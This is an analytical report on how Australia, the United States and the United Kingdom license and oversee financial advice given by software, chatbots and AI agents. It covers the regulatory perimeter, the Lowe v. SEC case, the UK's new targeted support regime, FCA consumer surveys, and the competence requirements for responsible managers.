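# Licensing, competence standards and discipline for AI that gives professional advice

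## What a professional licence does, and how advice came to be automated

A professional licence is official permission to do work that the law forbids without one. Doctors, lawyers, and firms that advise the public on investments and pensions all need one. Licence holders must prove their competence and good character, fulfil duties to their clients, keep records, and answer to a body that can take the licence away.

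Legislators wrote those conditions with human advisers in mind, but software now does part of the advisers' work. People also take money questions to general-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which answer questions in any field. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the board of the UK's financial regulator, reported that around 26% of consumers trust such tools for financial advice. Few of them realise that they will not be able to use the formal routes to compensation.

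Three national regulators have to decide how the old conditions apply. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) is an independent government body that oversees companies, markets, financial services and consumer credit, according to ASIC's *Our role*. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) administers the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It registers advisers who manage $110 million or more for clients and leaves most smaller ones to the states, according to *Investment Advisers*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) dates from 2013 and regulates the conduct of around 35,500 firms, by its own count. Australia grants an "AFS licence", the SEC "registration" and the FCA "authorisation". All three are licences in the ordinary sense, because they permit the holder to give regulated advice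 as a business, which is unlawful without a licence or an exemption. The three countries differ in what they legally count as advice.

### Why the client needs protecting

Someone who buys a bad pension plan may not find out for twenty years, and even then cannot easily tell bad advice from a bad market. Economists call services like pension advice credence goods. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines these as goods and services where the expert knows more than the customer about what the customer needs. For example, a driver can see that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new engine.

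Three kinds of harm follow. In undertreatment, the customer gets something simpler than they need, as when a client with debts and a failing business receives a standard savings plan. In overtreatment, the customer gets more than they need, as when an adviser moves a client into a new product although the old one was fine. Overcharging means billing for work that nobody did. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also show that a market can prevent these harms without a regulator if three conditions hold. Customers must be similar, it must be efficient for one expert to do both the diagnosis and the repair, and the customer must be able either to verify what the expert did or to hold the expert liable for doing too little. Experts then have reason to post prices that make honesty profitable. Financial advice meets these conditions badly, because clients differ a great deal and product commissions give advisers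 income separate from the client's fee.

ASIC's *Shadow shopping study of financial advice* (2012) showed how little clients can tell about the quality of the advice they receive. ASIC collected 64 pieces of retirement advice that real consumers had sought for themselves, and graded them against benchmarks it had developed with twelve experts. It judged 39% poor, 58% adequate and 3% (two cases) good. When ASIC interviewed each shopper for an hour, 86% called their advice good, according to Professional Planner's *Consumers can’t tell good advice from bad* (2012).

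Part of that gap is only a matter of wording, since a client who calls adequate advice "good" is not far wrong. But even if every client who received adequate or good advice was satisfied, at least a quarter of all the shoppers received poor advice and praised it. The sample is small and predates a round of Australian reforms, so it is weak evidence of how good advisers are today, but it is much better evidence of how clients judge advice. All 36 firms that gave the advice were licensed, which is a reason not to put great faith in licences.

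The classic explanation of why states license professionals comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article on medical care. A patient who knows less than the doctor cannot enforce standards of care, and so relies on a general belief in the doctor's ability, which strict entry requirements help justify. Arrow also described two alternatives to licensing, which shuts out everyone who fails to qualify. The state can certify the qualified and let others practise too, or it can do nothing. He thought the choice should depend on how hard it is for customers to choose unaided and on what happens when they choose wrongly. That test applies equally to a program, and it may give different answers for a question about budgeting and a question about moving a life's savings.

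### The parts of a licensing regime

Every licensing regime starts by reserving some work for licence holders. Lawyers call the boundary of that work the perimeter. Without it, a regulator could not stop someone from doing the work by refusing them a licence.

Applicants then have to show competence and character. According to guidance from NASAA, the association of state and provincial securities regulators in North America, most US states that license individual investment advisers require the Series 65 examination and a background check. Arrow's colleague Reuben Kessel pointed out in the 1960s that an entry test guarantees training but not good performance years later, when the techniques have changed.

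Duties to the client fill some of that gap, because they apply to each piece of advice. In Arrow's account, physicians must keep self-interest out of their advice and treat according to the needs of the case. In financial law, a suitability duty requires advice to fit the client's circumstances, aims and tolerance of loss, and a fiduciary duty requires the adviser to act in the client's interest with care and loyalty. The UK's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

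A duty is worth little unless someone can check that advisers meet it, and clients are badly placed to do so. The regulator therefore supervises firms after licensing them, and requires records that show an outsider what the adviser knew and recommended. ASIC could fault the advice in its 2012 sample for thin enquiries into clients' circumstances, or for unexplained switches between products, because it had documents to read.

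The last two functions are discipline and redress, which people often confuse. Discipline protects future clients through measures such as the infringement notices, civil penalties, bans on individuals and prosecution listed in ASIC's *Powers*. Redress is for a client who has already been harmed, who wants compensation or a correction and may care very little whether the adviser keeps the licence. A regime can be strong on discipline and weak on redress, or the reverse.

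### Licensing a person or licensing a firm

In medicine and law, the licence belongs to a named human being. A doctor keeps the same licence when moving between hospitals, and a doctor who loses it cannot practise at any of them.

Financial regulation mostly attaches the licence to the business. ASIC says it licenses and monitors financial services businesses. In the United States, the advisory firm holds the registration and its representatives do the work on its behalf, according to NASAA's overview of the rules. Regulators also oversee individuals. US states require an examination, ASIC can ban individuals, and the FCA authorises or registers some individuals as well as firms. A sole trader in the US may need both a firm's licence and an individual's.

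This difference did much to allow software to give professional advice. A bar would not accept a program as an examination candidate, but a company can hold a licence and give its advice through a program. In Australia, ASIC's *RG 255 Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016) explains how a firm with no human adviser in direct contact with clients can obtain an AFS licence and comply with its terms. US rules recognise "internet advisers", which work almost entirely through an interactive website, as a class of firm under federal registration. In both countries the firm holds the licence and uses the program. Proposals to license the AI system itself would break with that arrangement.

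### What licensing costs

The standard objection to licensing is that it keeps people out of an occupation and so makes its services more expensive. Arrow took this for granted. The best-known attempt to weigh the cost against the benefit is *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022). It compares workers in the same occupation across states that require a licence and states that don't. This is possible because US states license different occupations. Half of them license carpenters, for example.

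*The (negative) value of a job license* (Clement, 2020) summarises Kleiner and Soltas's findings on occupational licensing. Licensing an occupation raises average wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cuts employment in it by 29%. Customers value licensed workers more, but this offsets only 80% of the higher price. Higher wages repay workers for only 60% of the cost of getting the licence. Kleiner and Soltas put the net loss at 12% of the occupation's surplus, the combined gain that workers and customers draw from it. Workers bear 70% of the loss and customers 30%.

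Defenders of licensing reply that these figures come from the wrong occupations. Every US state licenses doctors and lawyers, so there is no state without licensing to use as a comparison, and Kleiner and Soltas say that their method reveals little about such occupations. Arrow also argued that the people a licence keeps out would on average be worse at the job, so a headcount overstates the loss of supply.

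Another difficulty is that Kleiner and Soltas infer the benefit of licensing from what customers will pay. That is reasonable for carpentry, where customers can judge the work, but ASIC's shoppers praised poor financial advice. Where customers cannot judge quality, their willingness to pay is a weak guide to it. They may undervalue protection that works, or pay extra for a licence that means little. The estimate is strong evidence against licensing as a general practice, but it does not settle whether financial advice should be licensed.

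Licensing has a drawback even if one accepts the defence of it. Arrow complained that medical licensing shuts out cheaper substitutes, so expensive doctors spend time on tasks that people with less training could do. Licensing may have a similar effect on financial advice. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice, by Mills's figures, and ASIC put the share of Australian adults who seek personal advice at around 20% when it announced its guidance in 2016. Licensing is surely not the only reason these shares are low. ASIC understandably welcomed automated advice as a cheap option for people who might otherwise have none. A rule that keeps a mediocre program off the market may leave those people worse off.

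### Three kinds of system

The automated advice that ASIC considered in 2016 is called digital advice, or robo-advice, meaning financial advice that software produces without the direct involvement of a human adviser. In its simplest form, it is a fixed questionnaire attached to a portfolio rule. The program might ask ten questions about age, income, goals and how the client would react to a loss. It adds up the points for each answer, then uses a table to match the total to a ready-made mix of shares and bonds. Two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio. Ten questions with four possible answers each allow 1,048,576 different sets of answers, which a computer can easily work through. Someone at the firm chose every question and every line of the table, and can be asked why.

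A language model has no such table and composes a reply to whatever the user types, which may be half a life story, a question about a divorce and a pension together, or a false assumption stated as fact. Developers train these models on large and varied data, and people then use them for tasks that nobody planned. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of AI in markets for expert services, cites consumer reports in which between 62% and 74% of younger American adults use generative AI to manage their finances. This flexibility makes the models useful but hard to regulate. Mills notes that a model may answer similar questions differently, may produce plausible falsehoods, and may leave the firm unable to show how the model reached a result. A questionnaire can also give bad advice, but an inspector can find the fault because the same answers always produce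 the same advice.

An AI agent is a model with tools and permissions that let it act for the user as well as answer, for example by filling in an application, updating a record or starting a payment. Mills warns that sellers stretch the word "agentic" to cover old rule-based workflows, and reserves it for systems that choose their own method and tools and decide when to ask a human. In March 2024, the longest software tasks that leading models could finish unaided about half the time were ones that take a person about four minutes, according to measurements by the evaluation group METR that Mills cites. By February 2026, they were tasks that take a person about twelve hours. Because an agent can act on its own recommendation without the client reading it first, bad advice can cause a loss immediately.

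### How much the client hands over

A system's capability is separate from its autonomy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step, while a simple program that rebalances a portfolio every month without asking has a lot, because the client only watches. Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user, and suggest that an outside body could certify the level at which an agent works. Mills adopts the same five roles for retail finance.

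| The human's role | Who does what | Mills's example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human does the work and calls on the system for help | Summarises the terms of a product |
| Collaborator | Human and system plan and act together | Compares savings products as the user refines the search |
| Consultant | The system leads and the human gives guidance | Builds a plan for switching and asks for preferences |
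| Approver | The system acts and the human signs off key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval |
| Observer | The system acts within agreed limits and the human monitors | Carries out approved actions and logs them for review |

In the middle role, the human is the consultant, and the agent runs the task and asks its user for preferences and corrections. The original scale and the body of Mills's review both use the term this way. It is easy to misread, because in ordinary speech a consultant is the one who gives advice, and Mills's own executive summary makes this mistake when it describes a stage at which the AI recommends and the human decides. The difference matters to a regulator because a client who decides on a recommendation has at least had the chance to refuse it, whereas one who is only consulted may never see the choice that mattered.

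Mills expects the risks to change along the scale. An operator has to judge whether the answer is right and how far to rely on it. Collaborators and consultants may rely on the system too much or challenge it too little. For an approver, much depends on how well someone set the permissions beforehand. An observer has agreed in advance to future decisions, and the money has already moved by the time one of them looks wrong.

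## When a program's answer counts as regulated financial advice

A company whose software answers money questions needs a licence to advise only if the answers are regulated advice, which Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom each define differently. Suppose a 58-year-old with all her pension savings in a bond fund asks whether to sell it and buy a particular global share fund. In any country, a reply that shares have earned more than bonds over most long periods, with bigger falls along the way, is information, while a reply that she should switch because she has nine years left before she retires looks like advice. The harder questions are mostly how to classify replies between those two and whether the company behind the program is in the business of advising at all.

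### Australia: how the advice looks to the client

Section 766B of the Corporations Act 2001 defines "financial product advice" broadly. It covers a recommendation, a statement of opinion, or a report of either, if it is intended to influence a decision about a particular financial product, such as a fund or an insurance policy, or about a class of products. It also applies if the recommendation, opinion or report could reasonably be regarded as intended to influence such a decision.

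The Act then divides advice into personal and general. Advice is personal if the provider has considered at least one of the client's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. All other advice is general. A provider of personal advice has heavier duties, including a duty to act in a retail client's best interests. A provider of general advice mainly has to warn the client that the advice does not take their circumstances into account.

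The Act's wording makes it harder for a software company to defend itself by arguing that it never meant to influence anyone's choice of fund, or that a statistical model does not "consider" anything. In each case, the test can also be met by what a reasonable person would think, even if the company had no such intention and the model considered nothing. Someone who has typed in her age, savings and retirement date, and got back a reply that mentions all of them, might well expect that the provider took them into account. The Act also expressly covers advice given by electronic means.

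A company also needs a licence to give general advice, although the duties are lighter. A chatbot that tells every user to prefer index funds to actively managed ones is giving general advice, because it expresses an opinion about a class of products. Newspapers can print such opinions without a licence because general advice is exempt in publications whose main purpose is something else. The exemption does not cover personal advice, so it would be little use to a company whose chatbot had told the 58-year-old to switch.

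### The United States: the business of advising

American law defines the adviser rather than the advice. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is a person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. The definition includes advice given through publications and does not refer to the client's circumstances, so sending a share tip to ten thousand strangers can fall within it.

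A 1987 SEC release sets out how the agency's staff read these elements. Compensation means any economic benefit, and need not be a separate fee for the advice. People are in the business of giving advice if they hold themselves out as advisers, charge for advice, or give specific advice on more than rare and isolated occasions. Specific advice includes a recommendation about a category of securities, such as mutual funds. Read literally, this would cover a company whose chatbot regularly answers paying subscribers' questions about funds, even if the subscription also includes other services.

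An exclusion covers publishers of genuine newspapers, news magazines and financial publications of general and regular circulation. The Supreme Court ruled on its scope in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after his convictions for offences that included misappropriating a client's funds. He kept selling newsletters that contained market commentary and recommended particular stocks, and the SEC sued to stop him.

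All eight justices who took part sided with Lowe, but they disagreed about why. Justice Stevens, writing for five of them, decided the case on the statute alone. He concluded that Congress had been concerned with personal advice given within a relationship of trust. Lowe's subscribers all received the same text, which was genuine commentary rather than paid promotion, and he did not time it to particular market events. The exclusion therefore covered Lowe for as long as his communications stayed "entirely impersonal" and did not develop into fiduciary relationships with individual subscribers.

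Justice White, writing for the other three, thought this reading stretched the exclusion too far. He considered Lowe an investment adviser under the Act, but concluded that forbidding him to publish on that ground violated the First Amendment. He thought a government may license someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client based on the client's own needs. Without that personal relationship, a licensing rule becomes a restriction on speech. Courts have had to consider this distinction in later free-speech cases about other professions.

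Neither opinion fits a chatbot well. The developer sells the same product to everyone, as Lowe did, and usually doesn't know who the user is. But the program writes each reply for one user, partly from facts she has supplied, and nobody else receives it. A reply that depends on her having nine years until retirement is hard to call impersonal, especially if the program also uses details she gave last month. It is less clear that this makes the relationship fiduciary, since she may know that nobody has promised her loyalty. On the majority's reasoning, then, the exclusion probably protects a chatbot less if it tailors its replies to the user, as people want it to, than if it writes general commentary like a newsletter's.

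### The United Kingdom: a particular investment

The UK definition is narrower in subject matter. It stands in article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order 2001, under Part II, *Specified Activities*. The FCA Handbook breaks it into five elements:

- The investment is a security, a structured deposit or a "relevant investment", a category that includes derivatives and some life insurance.
- It is a particular investment.
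- The recipient is an investor or potential investor, and receives the advice in that capacity.
- What the recipient gets is advice, and not just information.
- The advice concerns the merits of buying, selling, holding or otherwise dealing in the investment.

To fall under article 53, advice must concern a particular investment. The FCA Handbook's *PERG 8.26 The investment must be a particular investment* excludes generic advice, such as advice on financial planning or on the merits of investing in Japan rather than Europe. Generic advice may still count as a financial promotion, which has its own rules. The advice must also concern the merits of dealing in the investment, which the Handbook's *PERG 8.29 Advice must relate to the merits* defines as the pros and cons. Explaining what happens to an investor's rights on death, for instance, need not involve any advice on what to do about it.

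Oddly, a program could persuade the 58-year-old to give up bonds altogether, which may be her most important financial decision that decade, and stay outside the definition as long as it named no fund. Naming even an ordinary fund could bring it inside. Australian law would treat the advice without a named fund as advice on a class of products, and the SEC staff's 1987 reading would probably cover it too.

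For many firms that already hold a licence, advice must also amount to a personal recommendation before it counts as a regulated activity. This is a recommendation that the firm either presents as suitable for the particular person or bases on a consideration of that person's circumstances, and that it does not issue exclusively to the public. A licensed bank can therefore say more to its customers without giving regulated advice. An unlicensed company cannot rely on this narrower definition. Under the FCA Handbook, whether its advice is regulated depends only on the five elements, so a chatbot developer without a licence gains nothing under article 53 by arguing that its program treats everybody alike.

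### Targeted support

In 2026 the UK added a category between information and full advice. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) estimated that the markets for advice and guidance underserve around 23 million consumers. Firms had been reluctant to make suggestions to them because a suggestion too close to a personal recommendation would subject the firm to the full duties of an adviser. The government therefore created a separate regulated activity, "providing targeted support", through an order published on 30 January. A firm providing this support is not "advising on investments", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) (Providing Targeted Support) (Amendment)* (2026). The FCA made its final rules on 26 February, took applications from 2 March and opened the regime on 6 April.

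The FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review (Targeted Support) Instrument 2026* (2026) summarises the new activity. A firm uses information about an individual to place them in a group of people with similar characteristics or circumstances. It then recommends that the individual buy, sell, hold or otherwise deal in a particular investment, and presents this as suitable because they belong to the group. At the same time, it must tell them which characteristics define the group, and that the recommendation is not specific to them or based on a comprehensive look at their circumstances.

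In the pension example, a provider might define a group of customers aged 55 to 60 who hold only bonds, do not plan to draw their money for at least eight years, and have no problem debts. It would decide in advance what to suggest to that group, and tell each member which facts put them in it. The law firm CMS explains in *Targeted support* that the provider judges suitability for the group as a whole when it specifies the suggestion. But the provider must not go ahead if it knows, or ought to know, that the suggestion may be unsuitable for a particular customer, for example because of something the customer has volunteered.

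A traditional robo-adviser, with its fixed questionnaire and ready-made portfolios, comes close to this design. A language model fits it poorly because users constantly volunteer information, and any detail may be a reason not to make the suggestion. A firm could use a model to hold the conversation and keep the suggestions in a fixed table, but it would then need a reliable way to detect when a customer mentions something important in passing, such as a serious illness.

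Mills contrasts this with general-purpose tools, whose output may draw on individual prompts and broader knowledge of the consumer. A pension company that makes a deliberately impersonal suggestion needs the FCA's permission and must disclose how limited the suggestion is. If the FCA is right about the law, a chatbot's developer needs no permission, even though the chatbot can give the same person a far more personal answer.

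### The FCA's view of general-purpose chatbots

In March 2026 the FCA updated its perimeter report, a list of problems at the edge of what it regulates. It wrote that general-purpose models "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice, research, or decision making". People who use them are not receiving regulated advice, and they cannot currently turn to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves complaints against financial firms, or to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays out when a firm has failed. But a language model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter".

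Financial "advice" from an unregulated AI platform is also outside the ombudsman's remit, according to Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026), so the consumer may have to seek redress elsewhere.

On this view, the test is the tool's purpose. This is easy to apply at the extremes, with a product sold as an AI pension adviser on one side and a general assistant that also writes poems on the other. It is also easy to explain to the public, which seems to be the FCA's main concern, since its stated focus is on consumer understanding. However, the law may use a different test.

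### Is the FCA right?

The FCA concedes that people use AI systems to make investment decisions and that the answers can be wrong or out of date, yet it holds that nobody is receiving regulated advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, published in the trade title Professional Adviser, Gareth Fatchett argues that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". He tested it by asking several widely available models for discrete pieces of financial advice. He acknowledges that there are real legal complications.

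His method is right because article 53 applies to advice, not to types of product. A chatbot's reply telling the 58-year-old that she should sell the bond fund and buy the share fund meets all five elements of the article. She asked as an investor, and fund units are securities. The reply concerns a particular investment even if the model never names a fund first, because she supplied the name. It weighs the merits of buying and selling, and it is more than information because it ends in a recommendation. The developer's purpose in setting up the tool is not one of the elements.

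The FCA's conclusion could still be right, for a reason outside article 53. Advising is a regulated activity only when somebody does it by way of business. For most investment activities, a separate order narrows this further by requiring the person to carry on the business of engaging in them. The FCA has long interpreted this in its guidance to mean that the activity must be a business in its own right. A pub landlord who tells a customer to buy shares in a brewery is not in the business of giving investment advice, even if the tip meets all five elements. A developer can similarly argue that its business is selling a general assistant, and that fund recommendations are a by-product which it neither advertises nor charges for.

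The comparison is limited because the landlord gives only an occasional tip, while a popular chatbot may answer such questions all day, and developers charge for access to the better models. A bank is still in the advice business even if advice is a small part of its revenue. The argument would also weaken if developers earned money from financial questions in particular. If a fund company paid to appear in a reply, for example, it would be hard to call that reply a by-product. Mills lists referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing among the commercial models that could establish something close to regulated activity outside the perimeter before oversight adapts.

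A developer might also try to rely on the UK's version of the publisher's exclusion. Article 54 of the same order exempts advice in newspapers, periodicals and regularly updated news or information services, if the principal purpose of the whole is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people into investments. Purpose does count here, and a general chatbot's purpose is plainly wider than investment. But a chatbot is not a periodical, and it does not look much like a news service when it writes a private answer to one person's question about her pension.

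Fatchett therefore has the better argument about individual replies, and the FCA's stated reason does not come from article 53. The FCA can still rely on the business test, but that argument, though respectable, is contestable and depends on facts about each company's revenue. Both "obvious breach" and the flat statement that users "aren't receiving regulated advice" are therefore too strong. The FCA enforces the perimeter but does not set it, and a court would not have to agree with either side's summary.

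Mills also treats the matter as unsettled. His first recommendation is that, within three to six months of his report, the FCA should consider a review of general-purpose models outside the perimeter. The review would examine how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Lawyers would look at how the boundary between advice and guidance works in a conversation, how the business test applies to general-purpose tools, and how the rules on promotions and on arranging deals apply when an AI system is involved throughout. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

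The report came out on 6 July 2026, so the suggested window closes in early January 2027. On 19 October the FCA announced that it was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The article does not identify the seventh. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The FCA could still issue new guidance, which Mills thinks could provide the clarity without legislation. Guidance can explain how the FCA interprets the business test but cannot change the test itself. Whether Parliament should change it is a separate question.

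### What users believe

The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, carried out for the Mills Review, surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a bank account in April 2026, with quotas to match the population. Mills describes 26% of them as trusting general-purpose tools for financial advice, but the survey question was slightly different, and these respondents had rated such tools a completely or somewhat reliable source of financial information or advice. Among people who already used AI for money matters, 57% gave one of these ratings.

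The researchers also asked what someone could do if things went wrong after they got advice on investment options from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The wrong answers were that the person had a right to have the firm consider a complaint fairly, and that they could turn to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

| Group | Knew that neither route exists | Chose at least one wrong answer | Did not know |
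|---|---|---|---|
| All consumers | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| People who use AI | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| People who use AI for personal finance | 39% | 41% | 20% |

The last row is worrying because people who use AI for their finances are no more likely than anyone else to know that they have no recourse, and about twice as likely to believe in protection that does not exist. The survey does not show whether using AI makes people more confident or whether people who assume they are protected are more willing to try it.

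Younger investors make a similar mistake. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. On 24 July 2026, 44% of them believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected compensation from the ombudsman or the compensation scheme if AI advice went wrong. This sample is much smaller and narrower, so the figures are weak evidence about the wider population. Most respondents (73%) knew that AI can give inaccurate information, but many were mistaken about the law.

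About 16% of consumers use AI for at least one personal finance task, and 61% of those have it suggest what they should do, based on information they provide. This is close to what Australian law calls personal advice, or to the personal relationship that troubled the justices in Lowe. It also weakens the argument that people merely look things up. A minority (24%) go further and upload personal data or documents such as bank statements.

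In the UK, a client's mistaken belief that a chatbot is regulated does not turn information into advice. Australian law comes closer to making such beliefs a legal test. The test there is whether a reasonable person might expect the provider to have considered their circumstances, which is not quite the same as believing that somebody regulates the chatbot.

### Disclaimers, and then agents

The FCA's first practical response was to ask AI providers, without setting a deadline, to help consumers understand the limits of financial information and advice from their models. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, made the request in a speech on 19 October 2026, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reported that she called for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers".

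Disclaimers might correct the mistakes in the surveys if people read them, but they change the legal position much less. Under article 53, a recommendation to buy a particular fund is still a recommendation if it carries a warning. In Australia, a warning may affect what a reasonable person would expect, but a standard line at the foot of the screen has to be weighed against a reply that used the client's age and savings to reach its conclusion. A warning would probably help most in the United States, where a developer could cite it as evidence that no relationship of trust existed. The FCA's wording is also somewhat inconsistent, because it asks for disclaimers on "advice" from tools that, by its own account, do not give regulated advice.

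A month later, on 24 November 2026, the FCA took a firmer tone on agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a page addressed to regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reported that some agents will need authorisation at launch and others may develop into products that need it. Activities that may require authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. Calling a company a technology provider does not change whether it needs authorisation. The FCA added that it will use its powers to intervene against unauthorised services if necessary.

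Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, summarised the warning as a line that an agent crosses when it stops giving information and starts acting. Once an agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the firm behind it has to work out which of those activities need approval. This is good practical guidance for engineers, because most of them will know whether their product can make a payment. But it isn't the whole test, because advice on the merits of a particular fund has always met the five elements before anybody acts on it. Acting brings in further regulated activities, each with its own definition, and the firm can no longer argue that the program only supplied words.

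The warning also makes the distinction between general and dedicated tools harder to maintain. A developer may take a general assistant, which the FCA places outside the perimeter, and connect it to users' bank and pension accounts. Nobody has set up the underlying model for financial advice, but the connected product can carry out a fund switch. The FCA acknowledged that the questions become complex where language models rely on personalised context. An assistant that already holds a user's payslips, pension statement and emails about retiring early can give something very like personal advice in answer to a one-line question.

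### One pension question, four systems

In the table below, four systems answer the 58-year-old's question. Each tells her to sell the bond fund and buy the named share fund because she is nine years from retirement. The licensed adviser is a robo-advice firm. The money coach is a personal finance app sold by an unlicensed start-up. The chatbot is a general-purpose assistant on a paid subscription, and the agent can place the trades itself. Apart from the FCA's published views, the entries apply the definitions above, and a court might disagree with several of them.

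| System | Australia | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed digital adviser | Personal advice, given under the firm's AFS licence | Investment advice by a registered firm | Personal recommendation by an authorised firm; targeted support instead, if the firm has permission for it and suggests the switch to a pre-defined group with the required statement |
| Dedicated AI money coach | Personal advice, so the start-up needs a licence | The start-up is probably an investment adviser, and individual replies make the publisher's exclusion hard to claim | Probably inside the perimeter, in the FCA's view |
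| General chatbot | Probably meets the definition of personal advice; the developer's best argument is that it does not run a financial services business | Appears to meet the definition of an adviser; the open question is whether the publisher's exclusion applies | Outside the perimeter, in the FCA's view; the reply meets the five elements, so the outcome depends on the business test |
| Agent with account access | Personal advice, plus the separate regulated service of dealing in financial products | An adviser in all likelihood, since the agent exercises judgment over one client's money | May need authorisation for advice and for other activities, such as arranging deals or managing investments |

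The results depend heavily on how she phrases the question. Suppose she asks only whether someone her age should hold shares or bonds, and every system answers "mostly shares". In the UK, none of the first three systems has advised on a particular investment, and the start-up behind the money coach may not need authorisation for its answer. In Australia, the reply is still an opinion about classes of product and takes her age into account. In the United States, it may still count as advice on categories of securities.

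A chatbot that gives only generic answers, such as "mostly shares", can stay outside the UK definition of regulated financial advice indefinitely, but an agent has to choose a particular fund to act on that answer.

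## Who must be qualified, and who answers for the advice

A human financial adviser has normally passed an examination and is the obvious person to blame if the advice is bad. When software gives the advice, no one person fills both roles, so regulators have to decide separately whose competence to require and who answers for mistakes. Australia is stricter on competence, and the UK is stricter on personal accountability. The United States requires comparatively little of any named person at a firm that advises only through software.

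### Australia: a manager who could have given the advice

Under reforms the Australian Parliament passed in 2017, a person who gives retail clients personal advice on most investments must generally have a bachelor's degree or equivalent and pass an exam. New entrants must also complete a "professional year", and all advisers must keep up their training and follow a code of ethics. These requirements don't apply to a program. ASIC's *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (RG 255, 2016) explains in paragraph 255.52 that this is because algorithms generate the advice, so no natural person is directly involved in providing it.

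ASIC fills the gap through responsible managers, the people whose knowledge and experience show that a licensed firm is competent. Ordinarily, each must fit one of five combinations of training, qualifications and experience, and together they must cover every service the firm offers (RG 255.50). For digital advice, at least one responsible manager must also meet the training and competence standards for human advisers (RG 255.36 and 255.53). In 2016, ASIC expected only a few existing firms to fall short, those whose managers had qualified on ten years' relevant experience, and gave them six months to comply. A start-up without a suitable manager can instead operate as the authorised representative of a licensed firm.

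The condition requires the firm to have someone who knows what good advice looks like. It does not test the software, which may give poor advice even if the manager did well in the examination.

The consulting firm Mercer, which held an AFS licence, responded to ASIC's consultation on the plan in *Regulating Digital Financial Product Advice* (2016). It accepted that one responsible manager should meet the ordinary standard for such managers, but opposed making that manager also meet the higher standards for advisers, which were then still in a bill. Mercer argued that the bill covered practitioners, not managers, and that running a licensed business is a different job from advising clients. It added that the requirement would impose a cost on digital firms that providers of other advice did not bear.

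But Mercer agreed that someone involved in providing the tool should meet the practitioner standard, so the dispute was only about whether that person must also have a manager's authority. ASIC has the better case, because a trained adviser in the product team may notice that the program is recommending shares to cautious clients but have no power to stop it.

It is harder to tell whether the responsible manager must now meet the full 2017 standards. ASIC updated RG 255.51 in 2021 to describe the degree, the examination and the professional year, which it called "training and education standards". RG 255.53 still refers to "training and competence standards". A note to the guide uses that phrase for RG 146, an older set of rules for people who give only general advice or who advise on simple products such as basic bank accounts. Read literally, the guide might require less training of a digital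 advice firm's manager than of a human who gives the same advice. That can hardly be the purpose of the condition, and a cautious firm would appoint somebody who meets the higher standards.

### What the firm must understand about its algorithm

ASIC also expects technical knowledge, though not necessarily from the same person. Under RG 255.60 to 255.64, a firm needs at least one person with a general understanding of the technology and algorithms, and at least one with the skills to review the quality of the advice. The firm's people must understand the "rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithms", but nobody has to understand the code itself.

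Mercer had asked ASIC to confirm that a general understanding of the algorithm would be enough. Many firms rent their tools from developers, and Mercer did not want developers to have to disclose their algorithms in full, because the algorithm accounts for most of a tool's value. A firm that rents a tool would still know the tool's output and limits in detail, much as a human adviser knows what planning software produces without knowing how it works.

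This is a sensible standard for a questionnaire attached to a table of portfolios, because someone can learn the rules in an afternoon and what the firm knows about the output stays true until the table changes. With a language model, the firm can understand what it has built around the model, such as the instructions it gives and the list of funds the model may recommend. But nobody at the firm may be able to explain why the model gave great weight to one client's passing remark, and the developer may not be able to either. If the developer changes the model often, even detailed knowledge of its output soon goes out of date.

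### The United States: registration without an examination

The SEC does not examine anyone's competence before it registers a firm. An adviser that calls itself "registered" in its client brochure must add that registration does not imply a certain level of skill or training.

Rule 206(4)-7 of the Advisers Act instead requires a registered firm to adopt written policies designed to prevent breaches of the Act, review them at least once a year, and appoint a chief compliance officer to administer them. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it said that this officer should know the Act and have enough seniority and authority to make colleagues follow the policies. The officer does not have to pass an examination or know how to give financial advice, and holding the title does not by itself make the officer responsible for supervising the firm's advisers.

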